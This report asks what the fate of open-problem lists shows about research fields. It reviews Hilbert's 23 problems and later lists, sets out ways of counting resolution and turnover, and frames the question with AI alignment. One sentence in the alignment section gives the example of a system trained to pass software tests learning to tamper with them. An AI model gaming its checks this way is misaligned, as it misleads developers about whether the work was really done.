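# What the fate of open-problem lists shows about a research field, from Hilbert's problems to AI alignment

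## What is a list of open problems, and what could its fate show about a field?

An open-problem list is a published, dated set of questions that its authors consider unanswered and important for a field. The best-known lists come from mathematics, but computer scientists, natural scientists and philosophers also publish them, and AI alignment researchers have done so since about 2014. Because a list is dated, anyone can return to it years later and check what happened to each question. Researchers will have answered some questions, found others to be badly posed, lost interest in others, and made no progress on the rest.

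Who draws up a list affects which problems it includes and how they are worded. The most famous list is the work of a single leader, the German mathematician David Hilbert, who presented ten problems to an international congress in Paris in August 1900 and extended them to 23 in print. Several look too vague to have a definite answer. The historian Jeremy Gray, interviewed for the Simons Foundation's *Hilbert’s 23 Problems at ICM 2026* (2026), defends them as "vague for a purpose", because loose wording gave later mathematicians room to interpret them. The Clay Mathematics Institute, a prize body, had to word its Millennium Problems of 2000 so tightly that nobody could dispute what counts as a solution, because it offered $1 million for each. Committees also make lists, and probably lean towards questions on which their members can agree. Other lists come from curators, who collect questions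 that other people posed and record their status, as someone has now done for the many questions of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős.

A list can also change the field it describes. Hermann Weyl, a student of Hilbert's, said that solving one of the 23 problems put a mathematician in the "honors class". Gray attributes part of the list's fame to Hilbert's standing and to Göttingen, then the leading mathematics department in the world. So mathematicians may have answered some of the questions partly because Hilbert had listed them. An obscure author's list lacks this advantage, so comparing it with Hilbert's partly means comparing the authors' reputations.

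AI alignment is the field of research on how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Developers train these systems rather than writing out the wanted behaviour line by line. Training adjusts a system automatically until it scores well on some measure of success, but a system can score well in ways that nobody wanted. For example, a system rewarded for passing software tests may learn to tamper with the tests. The problem gets worse as systems become more capable, because people find it harder to check the work and because a capable system with the wrong aim can do more damage. The field is young, and its open-problem lists are one of the few ways an outsider can judge whether it is making progress.

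### Where the claim comes from

This report tests the claim that healthy fields answer their central questions and replace them with new ones. Hilbert (1902) gave the classic version in *Mathematical Problems*, the English text of his Paris lecture. He said that a branch of science is alive as long as it has plenty of problems, and that a shortage of them warns of extinction. He did not expect a shortage in mathematics, where "the supply of problems" is "inexhaustible" and each solution leads to numerous new problems. Strictly read, his sign of life is the supply of open problems, and he did not say how quickly mathematicians should solve them. He also recognized that problems can be dropped unsolved, since each age either solves the problems of the age before or "casts aside as profitless" the ones it does not want.

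Hilbert counted a proof that a task is impossible as a solution, such as the proof that the circle can't be squared or that the general equation of the fifth degree can't be solved by radicals (a formula built from arithmetic and roots). He also thought such proofs could be useful in themselves. People who failed to build a perpetual motion machine eventually asked what must be true of the forces of nature if no such machine can exist, and that question led to the law of the conservation of energy.

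One of Hilbert's examples shows that a count of solved problems can miss what a problem has contributed to its field. Fermat had asserted that the equation xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Nobody had proved this by 1900, but the attempt had already led Ernst Kummer to his ideal numbers, which Hilbert placed at the centre of modern number theory. A count made that year would have listed Fermat's problem as unsolved, though few problems had done more for the subject.

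Thomas Kuhn, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), explained why some fields answer questions so fast. In what he called normal science, researchers get their puzzles from a shared paradigm, a body of theory, methods and model solutions that they take for granted. A puzzle in Kuhn's sense has an assured solution, and there are rules about what may count as one. A cure for cancer, however urgent, may not be a puzzle, because it may not exist. Solving puzzles also leads to new ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* mentions constants to measure more precisely and approximations to improve. This looks very like the claim's healthy field, but Kuhn noted that researchers achieve it partly by rejecting questions, including some that were once standard, as metaphysical, as another discipline's business or as too problematic to be worth the time. Natural scientists,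 unlike engineers and many doctors, also need not take up a problem because it is urgent. A high success rate therefore depends partly on which problems researchers choose. Many alignment researchers do choose problems for their urgency, so by Kuhn's reasoning we should expect them to solve fewer, whatever their skill.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos wanted a way to tell good growth from bad in research. He judged whole research programmes, meaning sequences of theories built around a hard core of assumptions that their supporters protect. On his test, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains it, a programme is progressive if each new theory predicts facts that nobody expected and some of those predictions come true. Otherwise it is degenerating. Edmond Halley used Newton's mechanics to work out when and where a comet would return, and it did. Marxists, in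 Lakatos's telling, made bold predictions that failed, then added a new auxiliary hypothesis to explain each failure. People in a degenerating programme can be very busy, since each added assumption gives them something new to investigate. New questions are easy to produce, so the test is whether work on them yields anything that people did not already know. Lakatos allowed that a degenerating programme can recover, so even a bad decade does not prove that it has failed for good.

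Larry Laudan (1981), in *The Philosophy of Progress*, came closest to defining progress as something one could count. He argued that science progresses when later theories solve more important problems than earlier ones did, even if some old solutions are lost and whether or not the theories are true. A theory solves a problem if, together with the initial conditions, it entails a description of the state of affairs that poses the problem. *In Praise of Truth and Substantive Rationality*, a commentary on Laudan's work, gives his measure of success as a function of both the number and the importance of the problems solved. Laudan admitted that his model still needed unambiguous criteria for telling one problem from two and for weighting their importance. According to *Laudan's Problem Solving Model (1993)*, chemists between 1840 and 1885 preferred Liebig's theory of acids, which had three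 major conceptual problems, to Lavoisier's, which had one. Either the chemists chose badly, or the count leaves out something they had good reason to care about.

### Counting what became of a list

Judging the fate of an old list requires sorting each of its questions as resolved, dissolved, dropped or persistent. A question is resolved if the relevant specialists accept an answer to it, whether positive or negative. It is dissolved if, instead of being answered, it proved ill-posed, too vague or undecidable from the accepted assumptions. It is dropped if it was neither resolved nor dissolved but researchers no longer list it or work on it. It is persistent if it appears in substantially the same form on lists made many years apart.

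A successor question is one that people could ask only because an earlier question was answered or made precise. Lakatos's work on mathematics contains a clear example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. The earlier question was whether V − E + F equals 2 for every polyhedron (a solid with flat faces), where V, E and F are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces. It does for a cube, since 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But for a picture frame, which has a hole through it, 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. This counterexample shows that the answer is no, and it raises a better question about what relation holds between the three numbers for all polyhedra, including those with holes.

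Sorting problems by status, or status coding, is a matter of judgement. Hilbert counted the old problem of proving Euclid's axiom of parallels from the other axioms as solved, because mathematicians had shown that no such proof is possible. If the question is instead whether the axiom holds given the others, it is undecidable and would be coded as dissolved. Solved problems can also reopen. Kuhn pointed out that after a scientific revolution researchers may lack an explanation for something their predecessors thought they had explained, which philosophers now call Kuhn-loss. The specialists who judge a problem's status are not neutral either. Kuhn asked whether the winning side in a revolution would ever describe its victory as less than progress, and the winners also train the next generation, who learn the subject from their textbooks.

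With the sorting done, two fractions carry most of the information:

Resolution rate = (questions on the list resolved by a given date) ÷ (all questions on the list)

Turnover = (questions on the later list that were not on the earlier one) ÷ (all questions on the later list)

Dividing the resolution rate by the number of years elapsed gives an annual figure.

Suppose a committee publishes ten questions. Ten years later, specialists have resolved three, one has dissolved, researchers have dropped two, and four persist. The committee then publishes a new list containing those four and six new questions. The resolution rate is 30%, which averages 3% a year, or 40% if dissolution counts. Turnover is 60%, because six of the ten questions are new. Three of those six are successor questions that came out of answers, so answers account for half of the turnover. The other three came from something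 else, perhaps a new instrument or a change in the committee's membership.

These percentages are less reliable than they look because of Laudan's two missing criteria. If the committee had split one of the resolved questions into three parts, all since answered, the resolution rate would be 5/12, or 42%. If it had merged the three resolved questions into one, the rate would be 1/8, or 12.5%, even though the research would be the same. Weighting also changes the rate. If the four persistent questions are the ones everybody cares about, and each counts three times as much as any other, the rate falls from 30% to 3/18, about 17%. Turnover also depends on the length of the later list. A new list of twenty questions that still included the same four old ones would show turnover of 80%.

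### Four cases

Answering and replacing can each happen without the other, which leaves four possibilities.

| Case | Resolution rate | Later list |
|---|---|---|
| Answered and replaced | High | Mostly new questions, many of them successors |
| Answered and not replaced | High | Short, with little that is new |
| Replaced without being answered | Low | Mostly new questions, few of them successors |
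| Neither | Low | Much the same as the old list |

The claim describes a field whose questions are answered and replaced. Kuhn's best illustration is mechanics after Newton. Newton had ignored the planets' pull on one another when he derived the laws of planetary motion, and the resulting gap between his theory and telescope observations gave Euler, Lagrange, Laplace and Gauss problems to work on. Attempts to derive the moon's motion failed for so long that several scientists proposed changing the law of gravitation. In 1750, one of them found how to apply the law without changing it.

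For Hilbert, a field would be close to extinction if its questions were answered and no new ones replaced them. That may be true of mathematics, where solving problems is much of the point, but it is less obviously true of a field with a practical goal. If alignment researchers solved their central problems and no new ones appeared, most of them would presumably be glad.

When a field replaces its questions without answering them, the cause may be fashion, but researchers can also have good reasons to drop a question. In the eighteenth century, some experimenters measured electrical attraction with pan balances and got results that were neither consistent nor simple, so their colleagues gave them little attention. Kuhn argued that Coulomb later succeeded because he had a theory he could use to decide what apparatus to build. Before then, a list-keeper could correctly have marked the question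 as dropped, but would have been wrong to conclude that dropping it was foolish.

A field seems to have stagnated when its questions are neither answered nor replaced, and outsiders most often think of philosophy this way. But a question can stay open for centuries and still be answered, as Fermat's Last Theorem was proved in the 1990s after more than 350 years.

Turnover alone cannot distinguish the first of these cases from the third. Suppose the invented committee's ten questions all remained unresolved after ten years, but researchers dropped six because money and interest had moved elsewhere, and six unrelated questions took their place. Turnover would again be 60%. Even two specialists who each listed ten questions on the same afternoon, without consulting each other, would probably disagree about several entries. A reader who treated one list as the successor of the other would find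 turnover in a field where nothing had happened, so comparing two lists by the same author or body is more informative than comparing lists by strangers.

Turnover measures change, but progress is change for the better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress* (2002) draws this distinction and applies it to citation counts: a much-cited paper has certainly moved its field, but movement in the wrong direction is not progress. It also compares two travellers. One wants only to get as far as possible from Helsinki and can measure success by the distance from home, while the other wants to reach San Francisco and has to know how far there is still to go. Turnover is like the first traveller's measure, since it shows only how far a field has moved from its old questions. The resolution rate and the share of successor questions are better evidence because they show whether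 the new questions rest on anything learned from the old ones. They still do not show how far a field is from its end goal, and alignment, unlike pure mathematics, has one.

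## What became of Hilbert's 23 problems?

Mathematicians have worked on Hilbert's list for 126 years and reviewed it many times, so few lists can test the claim about healthy fields over a longer period. The table shows what happened to each problem. The last column gives each problem's status in the Simons Foundation's June 2026 review, *Solved, Unsolved and Unsolvable*, which uses "complicated" for both disputed answers and questions with no clear end point. Most of the names and dates come from that review and from the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Hilbert problems*, whose assessments date from 1998. A number field is the set of rational numbers enlarged with solutions of polynomial equations, such as √2.

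| No. | Subject | Outcome | Solver and year | Status, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is there an infinity between those of the whole and the real numbers? | Undecidable from the usual axioms | Gödel 1940, Cohen 1963 | Complicated |
| 2 | Consistency of arithmetic | No proof from arithmetic's own axioms; a proof from stronger ones | Gödel 1931, Gentzen 1936 | Complicated |
| 3 | Cutting one solid into another of equal volume | Not always possible | Dehn 1900 | Resolved |
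| 4 | Geometries in which straight lines are shortest | Answers on some readings | Pogorelov 1973 | Too vague |
| 5 | Continuous groups without assuming differentiability | Assumption unnecessary; broader version open | Gleason, Montgomery and Zippin 1952 | Some cases |
| 6 | Axioms for physics | Axioms for probability; fluid equations from particle laws; no general system | Kolmogorov 1933; Deng, Hani and Ma 2025 | Some cases |
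| 7 | Are powers such as 2^√2 transcendental (not the root of any polynomial with whole-number coefficients)? | Yes | Gelfond and Schneider 1934 | Resolved |
| 8 | Riemann hypothesis and other questions about primes | Machine-checked proof of the hypothesis; other parts open | Alpöge with Claude, November 2026 | Unresolved (before the proof) |
| 9 | General reciprocity law in number fields | Law for the "abelian" case | Artin 1927 | Complicated |
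| 10 | A method to tell whether an equation has whole-number solutions | No such method exists | Matiyasevich 1970 | Resolved |
| 11 | Classifying quadratic forms over number fields | Solved in one setting | Hasse 1924 | Some cases |
| 12 | Generating the abelian extensions of any number field | Known for a few kinds of field | None | Unresolved |
| 13 | Solving seventh-degree equations with functions of two variables | Possible with continuous functions; algebraic version open | Kolmogorov and Arnold 1957 | Some cases |
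| 14 | Do certain rings have finitely many building blocks? | Not always | Nagata 1959 | Resolved |
| 15 | Rigorous basis for Schubert's counting geometry | No consensus on whether the work is complete | Duan and Zhao 2020 | Complicated |
| 16 | Shapes of algebraic curves | Open even for degree 8 | None | Unresolved |
| 17 | Non-negative functions as sums of squares | Always possible | Artin 1927 | Resolved |
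| 18 | Symmetry groups, tilings and sphere packing | Answers to all three parts | Bieberbach 1910, Reinhardt 1928, Hales 1998 | Resolved |
| 19 | Smoothness of solutions in the calculus of variations | Yes, they are smooth | De Giorgi and Nash 1957 | Complicated |
| 20 | Existence of solutions to boundary-value problems | Yes in many cases | Many | Complicated |
| 21 | Differential equations with prescribed monodromy | No in the strict form, yes in looser forms | Plemelj 1908, Bolibrukh 1990 | Resolved |
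| 22 | Describing curves by single-valued functions | Solved in one dimension | Poincaré and Koebe 1907 | Some cases |
| 23 | Further development of the calculus of variations | No end point | Many | Complicated |

### Four counts of the same list

The June 2026 review marks seven problems as resolved, five as resolved for some cases, seven as complicated, three as unresolved and one as too vague. Counting only the seven fully resolved problems gives a resolution rate of 30%. The Simons Foundation's 2020 review, *Hilbert's Problems*, marked ten problems as unresolved and left the other 13 unmarked. Treating those 13 as resolved gives a rate of 57%.

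The reported resolution rate almost halved in six years, although the later review mentions no result overturned in that time. The 2020 reviewers had only one label, "unresolved", so they had to count each partly answered problem as either resolved or unresolved. The 2026 reviewers had five labels, and they moved the 1st, 4th, 5th, 13th, 19th and 20th problems out of the resolved group. They also moved seven of the ten unresolved problems into the middle categories, but cited recent work for only two of these, the 6th and the 15th.

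Other counts fall in between. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics describes eleven problems as solved. *David Hilbert's 23 Fundamental Problems*, from the MacTutor history archive at the University of St Andrews, lists ten problems as having an accepted solution and seven as having a partial or disputed one.

| Review | Problems it treats as resolved | Number and share |
|---|---|---|
| Simons Foundation, 2026 | 3, 7, 10, 14, 17, 18, 21 | 7 (30%) |
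| MacTutor | 3, 7, 10, 11, 13, 14, 17, 19, 20, 21 | 10 (43%) |
| Encyclopedia of Mathematics, 1998 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 9, 10, 14, 17, 21 | 11 (48%) |
| Simons Foundation, 2020 | 1, 3, 4, 5, 7, 10, 13, 14, 17, 18, 19, 20, 21 | 13 (57%) |

Only six of the 23 problems (26%) count as resolved in all four reviews, while 16 (70%) count as resolved in at least one. Similar totals can also include different problems. MacTutor and a widely read online tally both list about ten as solved, but the online tally includes the 18th problem and half of the 6th where MacTutor has the 13th and the 20th. The philosopher David Chalmers used much the same totals as MacTutor, about ten solved and seven partly solved, when he compared mathematics with philosophy.

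Most of the disagreement is about what Hilbert was asking. The Encyclopedia counts the 9th problem as solved because Emil Artin found the law for abelian extensions, a well-behaved class of number fields, and it assigns the remaining cases to a later research programme. The 2026 reviewers would count it as solved only with the general law. The Encyclopedia credits Aleksei Pogorelov with a final solution to the 4th, but the 2026 reviewers think the question is too vague to have one. The disagreement over the 18th is about the standard of proof. MacTutor lists it as only partly accepted and notes that the proof, Thomas Hales's work on sphere packing, was computer-generated. A full formal check of that work took about two more decades.

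Even the number 23 is open to dispute. In *A Sideways Look at Hilbert's Twenty-three Problems of 1900*, the historian Ivor Grattan-Guinness (2000) counted the questions inside each entry, and his figures add up to between 26 and 30, depending on whether the 2nd, 6th and 15th contain proper problems. He complained that Hilbert had mixed problems with research programmes, since the 23rd asked for further development of the calculus of variations and the same could be asked of every branch of mathematics. Splitting the entries would also change the dates of solution. Mathematicians had answered two of the three questions in the 18th by 1928, but the entry as a whole was unresolved until 1998.

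### Five ways for a problem to end

The 3rd problem was solved almost at once. Given two polygons of equal area, one can always be cut into finitely many pieces and rearranged into the other, and Hilbert asked whether the same holds for solids of equal volume. His student Max Dehn showed in 1900 that it does not. Dehn assigned to each solid a quantity that combines the length of every edge with the angle between the two faces that meet there, counting any angle that is a rational multiple of 180° as zero. Cutting the solid and moving the pieces leaves this quantity unchanged. A cut through an edge splits its angle into two that add up to the old one, and at any new edge the angles add up to 180° or 360°, which count as zero. A cube has only right angles, so its total is zero. The angles of a regular tetrahedron are about 70.5° and are not rational multiples of 180°, so its total is not zero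 and it cannot be cut up and rearranged into a cube. According to the Encyclopedia, Dehn had his answer before Hilbert gave the lecture, so the problem may not have been open when Hilbert presented it.

Hilbert's 10th problem was to find a method that determines whether any given Diophantine equation (a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients) has a solution in whole numbers. Nobody could have proved in 1900 that no such method exists, because mathematicians had no precise definition of an algorithm until the 1930s. Julia Robinson, Martin Davis and Hilary Putnam later did much of the groundwork for a proof, and Yuri Matiyasevich completed it in 1970. Together they showed that for any set of whole numbers that a computer program can list, there is a Diophantine equation with an adjustable coefficient that has a solution exactly when the coefficient belongs to the set. For some of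 these sets, no program can decide whether any given number belongs. A method for all Diophantine equations would decide this, so it cannot exist. Hilbert had expected a method to exist, but by his own rule a proof of impossibility also counts as a solution.

Mathematicians still debate whether the 1st problem has an answer. It concerns the continuum hypothesis, which states that no infinity lies between the infinity of the whole numbers and the larger infinity of the real numbers. In 1940 Kurt Gödel showed that the standard axioms of set theory cannot disprove the hypothesis, by constructing a mathematical universe that satisfies the axioms and in which the hypothesis is true. In 1963 Paul Cohen showed that the axioms cannot prove it either, by finding a way to add real numbers to such a universe so that the hypothesis becomes false. Both results assume that the axioms are consistent. The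 Encyclopedia calls this a solution in an unexpected sense. By the definitions given earlier, the question has dissolved, but the accepted axioms can change. Gödel believed the hypothesis was false and looked for further axioms that would disprove it. The search continues, and the Simons Foundation lists a lecture on it in the programme of the 2026 congress.

For about eighty years, mathematicians accepted a wrong answer to the 21st problem. It concerns differential equations whose solutions can break down at certain points, called singular points. If a mathematician follows a solution once around such a point, it may come back as a different solution, and the equation's monodromy group records these changes. Hilbert asked whether an equation exists for every choice of singular points and every monodromy group. Josip Plemelj published a proof in 1908 that one does, but in 1990 Andrei Bolibrukh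 found a counterexample. As the Encyclopedia explains, the answer is yes if the equation may have extra singular points that leave solutions unchanged when followed around them, and no under the strictest reading. A reviewer in 1950 would have marked the problem as resolved, and so would a reviewer today, even though the accepted answer has changed.

A change of interpretation can also reopen a problem even if the proof is correct. The 13th problem concerns the equation x⁷ + ax³ + bx² + cx + 1 = 0, whose solution depends on the three coefficients a, b and c. Hilbert believed that no combination of functions of only two variables could express that solution. In 1957 Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold proved that every continuous function of any number of variables is a combination of continuous functions of two, which seemed to settle the problem. However, continuous functions can be very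 irregular, and Hilbert had probably meant algebraic functions, the kind that polynomial equations define. The question is still open for algebraic functions. MacTutor counts the problem as solved, while the 2026 review describes renewed work on it. Lipman Bers saw this as normal. Writing about the 22nd problem for a 1974 symposium, he said that each generation of mathematicians "rethinks and reworks solutions discovered by their predecessors".

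### A machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The 8th problem changed status after the June review. Its main part, the Riemann hypothesis of 1859, states that all the nontrivial zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. These zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language's main mathematical library, declared "full confidence" in the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had confirmed that it proves the library's own statement of the hypothesis, and had run it through several independently written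 checkers.

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Michael Rubinstein (2026) reports that his own checks of all 175,187 files found no errors and that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. By 26 November he had also checked a rewritten version of about 76,000 lines. Explaining the proof is going more slowly, and Rubinstein's 265-page draft account for human readers still depends on thirteen hypotheses it does not prove. In Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Maksym Radziwill, a mathematician at New York University, says that the object of mathematics is the question "why?" and that the proof does not answer it. *Transformation* also mentions a 940-page proof by Alessandro Masullo, made without AI, which other mathematicians have yet to verify.

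The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute's prize rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, but a reviewer need not wait for the prize conditions to be met. It seems reasonable to code the hypothesis as resolved, because the dispute is about understanding and nobody has found a fault in the proof. Hilbert's 8th problem is then partly resolved, because it includes other questions about primes. One of them, Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, remains open.

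As the Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) points out, mathematicians have written many proofs that work only if the Riemann hypothesis is true. Those that need no more than Alpöge's result now hold unconditionally.

### Successor questions in number theory

Problems on the list also led to new ones, and the 12th did so without being solved. An extension of a number field is a larger field made by adding numbers to it. The extension is abelian if its symmetries, which shuffle the added numbers while preserving arithmetic, give the same result when applied in any order. Mathematicians knew by 1900 that every abelian extension of the rational numbers lies inside a field generated by solutions of xⁿ = 1, and that these solutions are values of the exponential function. Hilbert asked which functions have values that generate the abelian extensions of other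 number fields in the same way.

Work on this question produced class field theory, which describes all the abelian extensions of a number field using only arithmetic inside that field. The theory establishes which extensions exist but does not, in general, supply the functions that Hilbert wanted. It also let mathematicians ask precisely what the corresponding theory is for extensions that are not abelian. The Langlands programme, a network of conjectures that Robert Langlands began in the 1960s, proposes an answer that links such extensions to highly symmetric functions from a different part of mathematics. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem, an older problem, by establishing part of a correspondence that belongs to this programme. Every review still lists the 12th problem as unresolved, even though it led to some of the most important number theory of the twentieth century.

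The answer to the 10th problem led directly to new problems. Once Matiyasevich had shown that no general method can decide whether a polynomial equation has whole-number solutions, mathematicians could ask the same question about other number systems. Each number field has its own ring of integers, such as the numbers a + b√2 with a and b whole. If polynomial equations over such a ring could single out the ordinary whole numbers inside it, a method for the ring would also work for the whole numbers, which Matiyasevich had ruled out. The hard part was finding suitable equations for every number field. Peter Koymans and Carlo Pagano did so in 2024, proving that no method exists for the ring of integers of any number field. Alpöge, Manjul Bhargava, Wei Ho and Ari Shnidman gave an independent proof in 2025.

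A larger ring can make the problem easier. The Encyclopedia records that a method exists if solutions may come from the ring of all algebraic integers, which contains the integers of every number field. That left the rational numbers as the most prominent open case. Globes' *As AI cos make math breakthroughs not everyone is cheering* reports that an OpenAI model has proved that no method exists for the rational numbers, as one of 722 results the company released in October 2026. Lean had checked only some of those results, so this one should count as a claim until specialists confirm it.

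### How much of the 6th problem is settled?

Hilbert asked for axioms of physics and named two areas. One was probability, for which Kolmogorov supplied axioms in 1933. The other was how to get from the "atomistic view", in which matter consists of particles, to the equations that describe a fluid as a continuous substance. Yu Deng, Zaher Hani and Xiao Ma published a derivation of these equations from the particle view in 2025.

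"Hilbert's sixth problem: derivation of fluid equations via Boltzmann's kinetic theory" starts with a gas of hard spheres that move by Newton's laws and collide like billiard balls. From this it derives the Boltzmann equation, which tracks how many particles are at each place with each velocity, and from that equation it derives the equations of fluid motion. Earlier proofs of the first step covered only a very short time after the start, too short for fluid behaviour to appear.

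If the proof survives scrutiny, it answers a question that Hilbert asked fairly explicitly, at least for a thin gas. It does not provide axioms for physics in general. Relativity and quantum theory came after Hilbert's lecture and enlarged the problem, and physicists still have no single theory on which to base such axioms. In 1998 the Encyclopedia described the 6th problem as "very far from solved in any way". The reviewers of 2026 call it resolved for some cases, which is fair to the new work but obscures how much of physics is left.

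### Did the list measure mathematics or steer it?

Hilbert meant his list both to forecast the course of mathematics and to guide it. He told the congress that anyone who wanted an idea of how mathematics would probably develop should look over its unsettled questions. In the same address, *Mathematische Probleme* in the German original, he also said that a good problem should be "a guide post on the mazy paths to hidden truths". With the 23rd problem, he openly tried to draw mathematicians to the calculus of variations, which he thought his colleagues undervalued.

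There is good evidence that Hilbert's list drew effort. Grattan-Guinness notes that studying the problems became a speciality in the Soviet Union, where Gelfond, Kolmogorov, Arnold, Pogorelov and Matiyasevich worked. Hilbert's students, including Dehn on the 3rd problem and Teiji Takagi on the 9th, made some of the early progress. The mathematician Terence Tao, interviewed for *OpenAI says its AI model has cracked one of Millennium math problems* (Metz, 2026), called the Clay Institute's later list a set of "lighthouses" that attract human effort. A list can also mislead people. The 2026 reviewers believe that mistakes in Hilbert's statement of the 12th problem probably delayed work on it.

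Still, much of twentieth-century mathematics developed outside Hilbert's list. Grattan-Guinness points out that Hilbert posed no problems in matrix theory, mathematical statistics or mathematical logic as a subject of its own. All three became established branches and later helped to solve several of the listed problems. The list also included little applied mathematics. Hilbert himself did not follow it closely. Between 1903 and 1910 he worked mainly on integral equations, which contributed to functional analysis, another subject he had left out.

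Separating the two effects would require comparing Hilbert's problems with questions from 1900 that were equally hard and important but that he did not list. Fermat's Last Theorem and the three-body problem (how three masses move under their mutual gravity) are the obvious candidates from outside the numbered list, but they make a poor comparison because they were already famous and Hilbert discussed both in his introduction. Without a better comparison, nobody can say how many of the solutions are due to the list's fame. Even the strictest resolution rate, 26% to 30%, may be too high an estimate for the less celebrated questions open in 1900.

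## How have other famous lists in mathematics and computer science fared?

Mathematicians and computer scientists have published many lists modeled on Hilbert's. Of the five below, one has had more than 90% of its questions answered and another has had none answered. The counts include only complete answers. The December 2026 counts include the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem as solved, although the Clay Mathematics Institute has not yet accepted either solution.

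| List | Year | Maker | Size | Resolved | Date of count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landau's problems on primes | 1912 | One mathematician, in a congress lecture | 4 | 0 (0%) | End of 2025 |
| Garey and Johnson's problems of unknown complexity | 1979 | Two computer scientists, in a textbook | 12 | 10 (83%) | End of 2025 |
| Thurston's questions on three-dimensional spaces | 1982 | The leader of a research programme | 24 | 22 (92%) | 2012 |
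| Smale's problems | 1998 | One mathematician, by invitation | 18 | 3 (17%) | End of 2025 |
| | | | | 6 (33%) | December 2026 |
| Millennium Prize Problems | 2000 | A prize institute's advisers | 7 | 1 (14%) | End of 2025 |
| | | | | 3 (43%) | December 2026 |

How the makers chose their problems seems to matter much more than a list's age. Landau's list is the oldest and has the lowest share of problems solved, while Thurston's reached 92% in thirty years.

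### Landau's four problems

The German number theorist Edmund Landau presented four problems at the 1912 International Congress of Mathematicians in Cambridge, saying they could not be attacked with the mathematics of the time. He asked whether every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes (Goldbach's conjecture), whether infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, whether a prime always lies between two consecutive squares, and whether infinitely many primes have the form n² + 1.

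Number theorists have come close. In 1973 Chen Jingrun proved that every sufficiently large even number is the sum of a prime and a number with at most two prime factors. In 1978 Henryk Iwaniec proved that n² + 1 has at most two prime factors for infinitely many n. Both results allow one prime factor too many because they rely on sieves, which find primes by striking out the multiples of smaller primes. A sieve alone cannot distinguish numbers with an odd number of prime factors from numbers with an even number.

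Even the Riemann hypothesis is not strong enough to solve the problem about squares. It implies that the gap after a prime p is at most a constant times √p × log p, but consecutive squares near p are only about 2√p apart. Landau chose problems that no method could solve at the time, and the methods mathematicians have invented since then are still slightly too weak.

### Lists that came with methods

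Michael Garey and David Johnson published their twelve problems in *Computers and Intractability* (1979), a textbook on which computing tasks are feasible. A task is in the class P if it has a fast algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. It is NP-complete if a proposed solution is quick to check and every other task with that property can be translated into it. A fast algorithm for one NP-complete task would give a fast algorithm for all of them. Researchers could settle an entry on the list by finding a fast algorithm for it or by translating a known NP-complete task into it, and by 1979 they knew hundreds of NP-complete tasks.

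By 1982, researchers had settled six of the twelve open problems listed in Michael Garey and David Johnson's *Computers and Intractability* (1979). Leonid Khachiyan found a fast algorithm for linear programming in 1979. László Lovász and Paul Seymour each found one for another problem, and Ian Holyer and Mihalis Yannakakis proved three more NP-complete. Researchers had settled another four by 2006, including testing whether a number is prime, for which Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a fast algorithm in 2002. Of the ten answers, five were fast algorithms and five were proofs that the problem is at least as hard as the NP-complete ones.

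Two problems remained unsolved at the end of 2025. One concerns scheduling tasks on three processors when some tasks must finish before others start. The other, graph isomorphism, concerns how hard it is to tell whether two networks are the same apart from their labels. László Babai announced an algorithm in 2015 that is almost fast enough to put graph isomorphism in P. The problem may be neither in P nor among the hardest in NP, since Richard Ladner proved in 1975 that such problems exist if P and NP differ.

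Researchers have resolved 83% of Garey and Johnson's problems, but the field's main question, whether P and NP differ, is still open. If they do, there are tasks whose solutions are quick to check but not quick to find. Garey and Johnson's problems were about where particular tasks belong in a classification, and researchers could answer them without knowing whether the two classes are different.

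William Thurston's questions about three-manifolds were even more closely connected to existing methods. A three-manifold is a space that looks like ordinary three-dimensional space near every point but may have a different overall shape. In *Three Dimensional Manifolds, Kleinian Groups and Hyperbolic Geometry*, Thurston (1982) started from a nineteenth-century result that every closed surface can be given a geometry of constant curvature. His geometrization conjecture proposed a three-dimensional analogue, in which every compact three-manifold can be cut into pieces that each have one of eight uniform geometries. He had already proved this for a large class of manifolds, and most of his other questions concerned completing or using the same theory.

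Sources disagree about how many questions are on Thurston's list and whether all of them have been resolved. The encyclopedia article *Thurston's 24 questions* counts 22 of 24 as resolved by 2012. Scientific American's *Getting into Shapes* counts 23 questions and reports that a proof announced in March 2012 resolved the last of them. Ian Agol produced that proof, building on work by Daniel Wise and others, and it settled four of Thurston's questions at once. One of the two unresolved questions on the longer count is to prove that the volumes of hyperbolic three-manifolds are not all rational multiples of one another. This is largely a number theory problem, so the geometric methods that answered the others were less help.

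### Smale's list and the Jacobian conjecture

In the 1990s the Russian mathematician Vladimir Arnold invited several colleagues to propose problems for the next century. The American mathematician Stephen Smale replied with *Mathematical Problems for the Next Century* (1998). He wanted problems that he knew personally and could state simply, and he thought even failed attempts at them should be valuable. His 18 problems range from celestial mechanics to economics, and the last asks about the limits of human and artificial intelligence. The problems had no common programme, so progress on one rarely helped with the others.

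By the end of 2025 mathematicians had fully solved three of Smale's problems. Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture, which was the 2nd. Warwick Tucker settled the 14th in 2002 by proving that the equations of a simplified weather model have the chaotic behaviour seen in computer simulations. The 17th was about solving systems of polynomial equations quickly on average, and Pierre Lairez completed the answer in 2017 after work by several others. At least four more problems had partial answers.

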